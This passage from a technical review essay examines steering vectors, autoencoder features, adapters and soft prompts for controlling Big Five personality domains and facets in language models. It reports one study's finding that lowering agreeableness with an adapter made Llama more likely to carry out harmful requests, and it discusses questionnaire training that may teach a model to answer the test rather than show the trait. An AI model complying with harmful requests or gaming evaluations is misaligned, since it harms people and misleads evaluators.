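On their own, the two kinds of vector were about equally accurate, never more than one character apart. The autoencoder vectors were much more stable on Mistral-7B. With them, 3% to 7% of answers repeated themselves, broke character or ran on into further turns of the dialogue, compared with 26% to 29% with the difference-of-means vectors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the program added the autoencoder vectors at the middle of the network and the others at every layer.

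The questions and the judge measured only the five domains, and the paper describes no facet targets for the characters, so these numbers don't show whether the method can steer individual facets. A system that raised all six extraversion facets together could score perfectly. The obvious comparison would use five domain vectors made from the same 15,000 sentences. If they matched as many characters, the thirty separate vectors would have added nothing.

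The study shows good control of domains with vectors built from facet data. Its materials would make a real test of facet control fairly easy to run by applying each vector in both directions, giving the model the IPIP-NEO-120 and filling in the thirty-by-thirty table of changes described earlier.

### One feature per domain

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) also pooled facet data into domains. Experts at Peking University matched situations to the facets of the NEO PI-R, and a language model wrote two reactions to each situation, one high in the facet and one low. The researchers combined the pairs from each domain's six facets, giving 500 pairs per domain.

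They searched for useful features in an existing sparse autoencoder for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each feature they counted the sentences in which it fired (had a value above zero) and calculated

frequency difference = |share of high sentences − share of low sentences|

They kept features with a large enough difference that also fired in at least 20% of one kind of sentence. For example, in a reworded version of the sentences, their extraversion feature fired in 446 of the 500 high reactions and 148 of the low ones.

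However, a feature that responds to a trait doesn't necessarily cause it. One conscientiousness feature fired in 88% of high-conscientiousness sentences and 10% of low ones, yet the model's answers hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues turned it up or down. They therefore steered with every candidate and read the answers to six open questions, one per facet. A judge model approved 286 of the 723 candidates, and psychologists approved 138. They agreed on only 103, so the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the judge's choices. In the final procedure, psychologists reviewed the judge's decisions.

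They then tested one feature per domain on TRAIT, the scenario questions described earlier. The table shows the percentage of high-trait choices when they steered each feature up and down.

| Domain | No steering | Autoencoder feature, up / down | Difference-of-means vector, up / down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 52 | 54 / 52 | 61 / 35 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 90 / 83 | 72 / 76 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 66 / 40 | 30 / 14 |
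| Agreeableness | 71 | 78 / 63 | 81 / 42 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 44 / 10 | 93 / 13 |

The features moved every domain in the intended direction, but openness barely changed. The difference-of-means vectors moved openness and agreeableness much further, but they lowered conscientiousness and extraversion scores whichever way the researchers steered. Their neuroticism scores mean little because only 14% to 28% of the answers were usable.

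The features may be narrower than the domains they represent. The extraversion feature responded most to words like "energy", "enthusiasm", "lively" and "joy", which suggests Activity Level and Cheerfulness more than Assertiveness. The agreeableness feature responded to "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", which fit Sympathy better than Modesty. This is only a guess from word lists, but Zhang and colleagues could check it without new data. They wrote each pair for a known facet, so they could count how often a feature fires on each facet's pairs.

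Turning up the extraversion feature also changed the model's scores on a test of social intelligence. Its score for expressive skill rose from 45% to 52%, but its score for regulating goals fell from 39% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues point out that extraverted people have similar strengths and weaknesses. The result could also mean that the extraversion feature interferes with conscientiousness.

### Interference between domain vectors

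Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, measured how much the five domain vectors overlap. They calculated difference-of-means vectors at many layers from texts in the BIG5-CHAT dataset and combined them into one vector per domain. These are the cosine similarities between the domain vectors.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
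| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.68 | 0.04 | | |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.25 | |
| Neuroticism | −0.48 | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.55 |

Adding a unit vector with coefficient α moves the activations along another unit vector by α times their cosine. Raising extraversion by 1 therefore also moves the activations 0.68 along the openness direction. The vectors for the four desirable domains have positive cosines with each other and negative cosines with neuroticism, as would happen if all five reflected a shared difference between good and bad impressions.

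One remedy is to subtract the overlap. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of *c*, subtracting *c* times the second from the first leaves a vector at right angles to the second. When Bhandari, Fay and colleagues separated all the domain vectors this way, steering became much weaker, though they give no figures. They therefore separated only the pairs that overlapped most.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (January 2026), three of the same researchers, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, tried five ways of reducing the overlap in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered each domain up and down, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five domains from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down for Llama-3-8B, using vectors at exact right angles to each other.

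| Vector added | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | 3.3 |

The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Averaged over the five rows, the spill ratio is about 0.69. Vectors that are perfectly separate at the layer where they are added can still have overlapping effects on the text, because later layers mix the activations again.

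Unlike in the earlier study, steering stayed about as strong after the separation, but fluency fell. For low openness, fluency dropped from 3.8 to about 2.8 on a five-point scale. One method, which removed overlaps one trait at a time, reversed some vectors, so trying to raise conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points.

Some of the interference may come from the judge rather than the model. The decimals in the results suggest that each row averages only eight to ten answers, one for each BFI-44 item about the target domain. If so, GPT-4o-mini had to rate neuroticism from answers about art and curiosity, and it may have marked enthusiastic answers as calm. Tests by Li's team found that judge models have difficulty telling which domain a text shows. A proper check would use questions about all five domains for every vector.

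### Evidence that vectors can be independent

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They made ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each domain, by comparing its activations under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. To test whether the vectors acted independently, they kept the "outgoing" vector at a strength of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale and extraversion by 1.9, a spill ratio of about 0.15. The pattern was similar at four neighbouring layers.

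This is careful work, but it covers only one pair of traits, extraversion and agreeableness. They had the second-smallest overlap in the table of cosines above, so they were a fairly easy pair, at least if Qwen resembles the model used for that table. Feng and colleagues found some overlap between domains, for example between "nervous" and "careless".

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, changed the training by fitting the vectors in sequence. Each vector comes from a classifier that separates texts high in a trait from texts low in it. They argue that a classifier trained only on ordinary activations may fail once another vector has shifted them. After training the first vector, they therefore applied it at random strengths and trained the second on both shifted and unshifted activations, then continued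 in the same way for later vectors.

These vectors could make Llama-3-8B extraverted, disagreeable and neurotic at once, while the other two domains stayed near neutral. Chaining separately trained vectors made the text incoherent before the traits had moved much. But separately made vectors can be combined successfully, as Feng and colleagues did by adding them at a single layer.

Hoppe and colleagues tested this one combination and tuned the strengths to achieve it. Success at that doesn't require independent vectors. Suppose the extraversion and openness vectors have a cosine of 0.68, and a developer wants to raise extraversion by 1 without changing openness. Two equations give the strengths:

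α(extraversion) + 0.68 α(openness) = 1

0.68 α(extraversion) + α(openness) = 0

The solution is 1.86 for extraversion and −1.26 for openness. Overlapping vectors can therefore still produce the intended profile if the developer knows how each vector affects every trait.

How researchers find the vectors probably matters too. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used regression to find the directions in Llama 3.3 70B that best predicted the domain scores of 406 fictional characters. These directions were nearly at right angles to one another. A difference of means picks up every trait that tends to accompany extraversion in the texts, while a regression can ignore whatever doesn't help predict the score. However, directions that predict well may steer poorly. *The Steerable Self* found steering with classifier directions unreliable, although Hoppe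 and colleagues succeeded with it.

### What this suggests for sibling facets

None of these experiments compared vectors for sibling facets, but we can infer from other results that they probably overlap more than domain vectors do. Sibling facets correlate more strongly in people than domains do, and GPT-4o exaggerated those correlations when it played real people. When the classifier trained on the 15,000 sentences made a mistake, it nearly always confused one sibling with another.

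A large overlap doesn't make separate control impossible, but it makes it expensive. To move one of two traits by 1 and hold the other still, the combined vector needs a length of

1 / √(1 − *c*²)

At a cosine of 0.68, the total push is 1.36 times as large as for an unopposed trait. At 0.9, it is 2.3 times as large. If all six facets of a domain had cosines of 0.9 with each other, moving one while holding the other five fixed would take a push 2.9 times as large.

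The actual cosines could be lower, because sentence pairs that differ in a single behaviour should give cleaner vectors than texts labelled only as high or low in a whole domain, and because some facets of the same domain, such as Modesty and Trust, are quite distinct. Tang and colleagues don't report the cosines between their thirty vectors, but anyone with the vectors could calculate all 435 in seconds as a first test. However, the experiments with right-angled vectors show that low cosines don't guarantee separate effects on the text.

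### How strong steering damages text

A larger push matters because the text breaks down past some strength with every method. Frising and Balcells got gibberish at strengths above 0.4. Others used strengths of 2, 5 or 12, but these numbers aren't comparable, because vectors differ in length and researchers add them at different layers. The failures look similar across studies. When Zhang and colleagues steered towards neuroticism with a difference-of-means vector, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck.

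Hoppe and colleagues therefore set generous limits in advance, allowing perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model) to rise by up to 50% and scores on a coherence benchmark to fall by up to 25%. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which steered the five domains with autoencoder features, also found that general language ability fell as trait expression grew stronger.

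Milder steering can still reduce accuracy somewhat. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues chose strengths that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5, then tested general knowledge (MMLU) and science reasoning (ARC-Challenge). Llama-3-8B lost at most 2.2 percentage points on MMLU and 6 on ARC-Challenge. Raising neuroticism lowered Ministral-8B's ARC-Challenge score by 9 points, and raising agreeableness lowered it by 8. Many of the smaller changes could be chance, since the ARC-Challenge test had only 500 questions. The fluency scores are harder to assess because the fluency prompt printed in the appendix has the judge rate the personality trait instead. This may be a printing error, since the fluency scores often differ greatly from the trait scores.

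How far steering can move a trait also depends on the model's unsteered score. In the *PERSONA* experiments, the "dependable" vector had almost no effect because the unsteered model already scored 93.5 out of 100. The "careless" vector raised its trait from 2.8 to 96.2, but the "self-interested" vector raised its trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, a small increase that Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered 53 traits and found that exaggerated and undesirable styles moved most. In one of its models, hyperbole rose by 42 points while respectfulness fell slightly. A single strength setting for all thirty facets would therefore have uneven effects, so developers would need to calibrate each facet in each direction.

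Judge models can make strong steering look better than it is. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that a judge may score a caricature higher than a subtle, realistic portrayal because the trait is easier to detect. A caricature of Assertiveness might also seem loud, busy and thrill-seeking, so steering that raises the Assertiveness score could also make the facet harder to distinguish from the other Extraversion facets.

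### When the prompt overrides the vector

Frising and Balcells asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. Steering shifted its choices from one set to the other. But when they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, including those meant to make it introverted. Steering also had little effect on answers to open questions, although the researchers judged this only by reading the answers.

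In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, autoencoder vectors worked best together with a prompt, probably because both steered the model toward the same character and the vector did not have to counteract the prompt. Even so, on Mistral-7B, adding the prompt to the difference-of-means vectors cut the number of correct characters from 20 to 10 on the original questions.

When a prompt gives the five domain levels of a facet profile and vectors supply the exceptions, it would be safer to state the exceptions in the prompt as well and use the vectors to strengthen them. Otherwise, for a character who is extraverted but avoids crowds, the Gregariousness vector would have to counteract the word "extraverted" in the prompt. In the only direct test here of a vector against an opposing description, the description had the stronger effect.

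## Training a personality into the weights

A prompt or a steering vector has to be supplied every time a model runs. Training can instead store a personality in the model's weights (the numbers it learned from data) or in a small network attached to the model. This takes more work at the start and requires examples of the personality.

The trained systems below all set and test domains. None has separate controls for the thirty facets, although some use text about facets.

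### What changes during training

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning. Researchers give the model a prompt with an example reply and adjust its weights to make that reply more probable. They can adjust the whole model, but it is cheaper to train an adapter. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves each weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

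A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter trains 131,072 numbers for that matrix, or 0.8% as many.

Preference training uses two replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in the studies below, minimises

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of a reply, β is a fixed strength, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the difference between the Δs reaches 10, the loss falls to 0.31.

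A third option leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to convert trait scores into a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors placed before the text as if they were words. Milano and Marocco used such vectors, along with trained changes to later layers, to simulate people. A soft prompt can represent any score from 0 to 100, whereas fine-tuning data usually have only "high" or "low" labels.

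### Dialogue based on Facebook posts

Little dialogue is labelled with the speaker's personality. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 replies by combining two sources. The first was 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its writer's Big Five scores. For each domain, they took the posts in the top and bottom thirds of scores and trained a copy of Llama-3-8B to continue a post from its first five words, given the domain and level (high or low).

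The second source was 10,000 everyday social situations from an existing dialogue dataset. In each one, Llama-3-70B wrote the second speaker's reply while the Facebook-trained model influenced its choice of words. For every possible next token, the program added the two models' scores:

combined score = large model's score + 0.5 × Facebook model's score

Each situation got ten replies, one high and one low for each of the five domains. When a friend asks whether his help made someone feel better, the low-agreeableness reply begins "Save it, Sharif."

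Two graduate students compared 200 BIG5-CHAT replies with replies Llama-3-70B wrote from a simple personality prompt. They judged the BIG5-CHAT reply more expressive in 50% of comparisons and the prompted reply more expressive in 10%. The results for realism were similar.

The Facebook labels are harder to judge. A classifier recognised the level of a domain from a single real post 93.8% of the time, which is suspiciously high given that Arumugam's team did far worse with life stories of about 2,500 words. A program may have estimated the writers' scores from what they wrote, in which case the classifier only had to learn that program's rules.

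Li, Liu and colleagues then trained adapters on the replies by fine-tuning and by DPO. For DPO, the rejected reply came from the opposite level of the same domain. The prompt still had to name the domain and level, so training strengthened the model's response to the label but did not remove the need for it. These are average scores, from 1 to 5, on a 120-item IPIP-NEO questionnaire.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, high / low | Llama-3-70B, high / low |
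| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt naming the domain and level | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| Prompt with a list of adjectives | 4.7 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO | 4.7 / 2.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that training beats prompting, but the adjective prompt did at least as well as training. They set that prompt aside because many of its adjectives also appear in the questionnaires. The objection is fair, but the trained models still beat only the plainest prompt. The small DPO model also failed on neuroticism, scoring 3.8 when set high and 3.7 when set low.

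The correlations between domains are the better argument for training. Li, Liu and colleagues compared them with those of about 619,000 people, using

distance = √(Σ (*r*(model) − *r*(people))²)

summed over all 25 cells of the five-by-five table. The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 1.55 for fine-tuning and 2.06 for DPO. The five diagonal cells always match, so dividing by √20 gives the typical error in one correlation: 0.47, 0.35 and 0.46.

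Fine-tuning came closest, but 0.35 is a large error for a correlation. If human domains typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.4, characters with unrelated domains would have a distance of 1.3 to 1.8, about the same as the fine-tuned model's. The model's correlations also came from characters with one domain set to an extreme, so they mostly reflect what happened to the other four.

### Adapters that can be scaled and added

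An adapter is a set of changes to the weights, so a developer can multiply it by a number or add it to another:

*W*′ = *W* + *s*₁Δ*W*₁ + *s*₂Δ*W*₂ + …

*Personality Vector* (2025) uses this kind of merging to set the strength of several traits. *Fusian* (2026) saves adapters at successive stages of training and learns to mix them to reach a target intensity. It does this for the Myers-Briggs types rather than the Big Five.

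The broadest test for the Big Five is *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each domain. It used DPO, with a teacher model writing both the preferred and the rejected replies, and then fine-tuned the model on its own reflections. In Llama-3.1-8B, every adapter changed its own domain more than the others. Multiplying an adapter by −1 roughly reversed its effect. Combining an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion changed each domain about as much as the separate adapters did.

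A trained personality also seems to last better through a conversation than a prompted one. When a system prompt lowered the model's openness, the trait drifted back to normal within 15 turns, while an adapter kept it low. The test covered one domain in one small model, with twenty conversations per setting.

The adapters had side effects, some of them useful. Gemma-3-27B showed less frustration with impossible puzzles when its neuroticism was lowered, but lowering agreeableness made Llama more likely to carry out harmful requests. A control adapter, trained to leave all five domains unchanged, altered how often the model wrongly apologised by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did, so part of any adapter's effect may come from the training procedure rather than the trait.

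### FATE-5: dialogue, questionnaires and naturalness

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) trained a soft prompt that accepts all five domain scores at once. A small network turns the scores into 64 vectors, and the language model stays frozen. They used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B.

The network learns from two losses, a dialogue loss weighted 0.6 and a survey loss weighted 0.4. The dialogue loss falls as the network makes example replies more probable. About 30,000 examples came from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 from Reddit users with known Big Five scores. The survey loss falls as the network brings the model's answers to the BFI-44 and the IPIP-NEO-120 closer to those of someone with the target scores.

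No real person has answered for every possible profile, so Cho and colleagues calculate the correct answers. For a target *b* from 0 to 100, they are

forward-keyed item: round(1 + 4*b*/100)

reverse-keyed item: round(5 − 4*b*/100)

With extraversion set to 75, the model learns to give a 4 to every forward-keyed extraversion item and a 2 to every reverse-keyed one. With extraversion at 60, the formulas give 3.4 and 2.6, which both round to 3, so the model learns the same answers for 60 as for 50. A model that learned these rounded answers perfectly would have a typical error of 7.2 points on random targets. Mixing 3s and 4s to average 3.4 would avoid this rounding error.

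The soft prompt made the model's replies less natural, so a second stage trains an adapter with DPO. The model writes five replies for each of 200 random profiles, and a judge model rates how natural each one is and estimates its five domain scores. The reward is

reward = naturalness − λ × error in the estimated profile

The best and worst replies form a training pair. With λ = 0, where only naturalness counts, the replies unexpectedly became much less natural. The judge's five-point scale produced so many ties that only 37 of the 200 profiles gave a usable pair, compared with 198 at λ = 1.

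Cho and colleagues tested the result on two inventories held out of training, the BFI-2 and the ten-item TIPI. When they varied the target for one domain from 0 to 100 and held the others at 50, the measured scores had Pearson correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the targets. On 25 random profiles, the typical error was 8.9 points for Gemma, 10.5 for Llama and 12.4 for OLMo. The next-best method, a numerical prompt, had errors of 18.0 to 25.4 points, and always answering 50 would give an error of 28.9.

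### Which method works best in conversation

For the dialogue test, two copies of a model with random profiles talked for ten turns on a topic chosen to bring out one domain. Three judge models then picked the speaker who showed more of that domain. Guessing would be right half the time, and no method was likely to reach 100%, because 19% of random pairs differ by less than ten points. The judges also rated naturalness, as did 59 people who read a tenth of the Llama dialogues.

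| Method, Llama-3-8B | Trait accuracy, judge models | Naturalness, judge models | Trait accuracy, people | Naturalness, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical prompt | 63.7% | 39.4 | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 77.3% | 2.6 | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| Trained vectors in the middle layers | 77.0% | 14.7 | 71.2% | 53.6 |
| Adapter generated from the scores | 66.7% | 33.8 | 69.9% | 66.2 |
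| FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Steering made the traits obvious but ruined the dialogue. The comparison is probably unfair to steering, because Cho and colleagues added vectors across half of the model's layers, while some of the milder interventions described earlier kept text fairly fluent. However, they did choose the steering strength on held-out data, after excluding settings that produced degenerate text.

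When judge models rate trait accuracy, FATE-5 averages 74.8% across all three language models and prompting averages 60.1%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. FATE-5 does not score higher on naturalness, where it averages 42.5 and prompting averages 44.4.

People rated prompting much more favorably. They found it the most natural method, and its trait accuracy was only 5.4 points below FATE-5's. People rated only ten dialogues per method, so this small gap is weak evidence that FATE-5 is more accurate. The judge models and people largely agreed about which dialogues were more natural (a correlation of 0.84), but the judges gave much lower scores, so their scores are useful for ranking methods but not as an absolute measure of quality.

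The prompt also matters. The baseline used the Big5-Scaler format from *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. In a separate test, adding a verbal level and a short description to each number, such as "20/100 (very low)" for conscientiousness, improved results on both measures.

| Version, Llama-3-8B | Trait accuracy | Naturalness |
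| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 |
| Without the second stage | 71.3% | 37.5 |
| Without the survey loss | 51.3% | 34.2 |
| Fine-tuning in place of DPO | 69.7% | 41.3 |
| Prompt with numbers and descriptions | 69.0% | 46.2 |
| The same prompt, plus the second stage | 60.0% | 48.8 |

A better prompt therefore closes about half of the gap in accuracy without training, and it produces slightly more natural dialogue. With 100 dialogues per version, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about nine points either way. For a developer with a capable model, a good prompt is still the sensible first choice. FATE-5 is more useful when exact levels matter or when a small model does not follow its instructions, as seems to have happened with OLMo (51.3% with the Big5-Scaler prompt).

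### Does questionnaire training teach the trait or the test?

Only FATE-5 was trained with the survey loss, which gives a model practice at answering questionnaires, so it should do well on them. Its errors were 8.9 to 12.4. On Llama-3-8B, steering vectors and the trained middle-layer vectors had errors of 28.8, practically the same as always answering 50, yet they showed the trait in dialogue as well as FATE-5 did. A fair comparison would train those methods with the survey loss too.

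Testing on other inventories helps rule out memorised answers to particular items, but the BFI-2 keeps some of the BFI-44's items, including "outgoing, sociable". A model can also answer new items correctly without having the trait. Han's team found that models are nearly perfect at recognising which domain a BFI item measures, so a soft prompt that conveys "extraversion, 75" would be enough to produce the right rating on almost any extraversion item.

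The stronger evidence is that removing the survey loss lowered trait accuracy in dialogue from 75.3% to 51.3%, which is no better than guessing. Training the soft prompt on questionnaires evidently also affects ordinary replies. I expect the effect to shrink with longer training on dialogue, because 3,000 steps of eight examples cover only about half of the dialogue data.

 Whether the trained traits also affect choices and actions, where models' self-reports have been a poor guide, remains untested.

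### Effects on reasoning, agent tasks and bias

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the side effects of prompting, fine-tuned adapters and steering. Their prompt contained examples of all five domains and an instruction to express one. For the high end of each domain, they tested general knowledge (MMLU), performance on AI assistant tasks (GAIA) and social stereotyping (BBQ). They used a classifier to measure how well the output expressed the trait. The table shows changes from each method's own baseline, averaged over the five domains.

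| Model and method | Trait expression (0 to 1) | MMLU, points | GAIA, points | BBQ bias score, average size of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt | +0.69 | −7 | +8 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, adapter | +0.74 | −7 | −6 | 12.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering | +0.39 | −26 | −7 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompt | +0.65 | −2 | −2 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, adapter | +0.75 | −1 | +2 | 8.9 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that adapters express traits best but reduce ability more than prompts do. Their averages support the first claim better than the second. Adapters and prompts lowered MMLU scores equally in Gemma and hardly at all in Llama. The GAIA results come from a single run of 53 questions, so a difference of eight points is about four questions. The damage from steering is much clearer. MMLU scores fell 45 points when they raised agreeableness, though they steered only the smaller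 model.

Adapters outperformed prompts most on agreeableness, raising it by at least 0.95 in both models, while prompts raised it by 0.50 and 0.32. However, the classifier came from the same project as the adapters' training data, so its scores may partly reflect the style of those examples.

Results from the BIG5-CHAT adapters suggest that the choice of training method matters more than whether the model is trained at all. Llama-3-70B solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems with no personality set. With neuroticism set high, it solved 76% after fine-tuning, 26% with a prompt and 15% after DPO. Nearly all of the apparent improvement from fine-tuning in the average over all benchmarks came from one commonsense test, on which the original model scored 27%, close to guessing. Without that test, the fine-tuned models average about 56%, the same as the original.

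### What a thirty-facet version would need

FATE-5's survey loss trains a model to score all six facets in a domain equally, because every item in the domain gets the answer implied by the same target. For the warm, assertive character from the earlier examples who avoids crowds and thrills, the correct training answer to all 24 extraversion items would be 3, so the model would learn Model A's flat profile.

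The fix is simple in principle. The network would take thirty inputs, and each answer would be calculated from the target for that item's facet. The IPIP-NEO-120 scoring key already matches items to facets. The 200 random profiles that FATE-5 used would cover thirty scores much more thinly than five, so training would need many more. Some profiles should come from real people, and some should give different scores to facets that usually rise and fall together.

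Dialogue is harder because the data have to show each facet. The 15,000 sentences from Tang and colleagues are a start, and Zhang and colleagues have a prompt for generating more. At BIG5-CHAT's rate of 20,000 replies per trait, thirty facets would require 600,000 replies.

Each reply also needs a rating on the other facets. FATE-5 labels a BIG5-CHAT reply as neutral on the four domains it was not written to show, although a reply like "Save it, Sharif" is not neutral on extraversion. With thirty facets, a reply written to show one would have 29 labels guessed this way, and the mistakes would be worst for the other facets in the same domain.

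Preference pairs should also contrast sibling facets. Training on pairs that contrast only high and low Assertiveness rewards any reply that sounds more extraverted. In a better pair, the preferred reply is assertive but no friendlier than average, and the rejected reply is friendly but no more assertive than average. Each of the thirty facets has five siblings, so covering every contrast in both directions takes 150 kinds of pair, or 15,000 pairs at 100 per kind.

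A separate adapter for each of the thirty facets would be easier to train, but the adapters might be hard to combine. In *Persona Cartography*, Llama-3.1-8B often became less capable when the strengths of five adapters added up to more than about 2. If the same limit applied to thirty adapters, their average strength would have to stay below about 0.07. Larger models tolerated higher totals, and facet adapters might interfere with each other less, but a single network with thirty inputs avoids the need to combine adapters.

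Two existing projects use facet descriptions, but neither trains a separate control for each facet. The training text in *Persona Cartography* describes assistants by individual facets, such as low Self-Efficacy, but each adapter covers a whole domain. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) puts facet descriptions into the prompts of fifteen adapted models, one for each domain at a high, neutral or low level. Those models detect personality in people's writing rather than express it.

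For the test, a developer could train on the IPIP-NEO-120 and hold out the 180 items that appear only in the longer IPIP-NEO-300, which leaves six unseen items per facet. The developer should also hold out combinations of facets, for instance by excluding assertive but unsociable characters from training and then asking for one. Comparing the system with a second copy, trained the same way but on only the five domain averages, would show how much the facet targets add. Raters who don't know the targets should then look for the same differences between siblings in ordinary conversation, because a thirty-facet survey loss could teach a model little more than how to answer the questionnaire.
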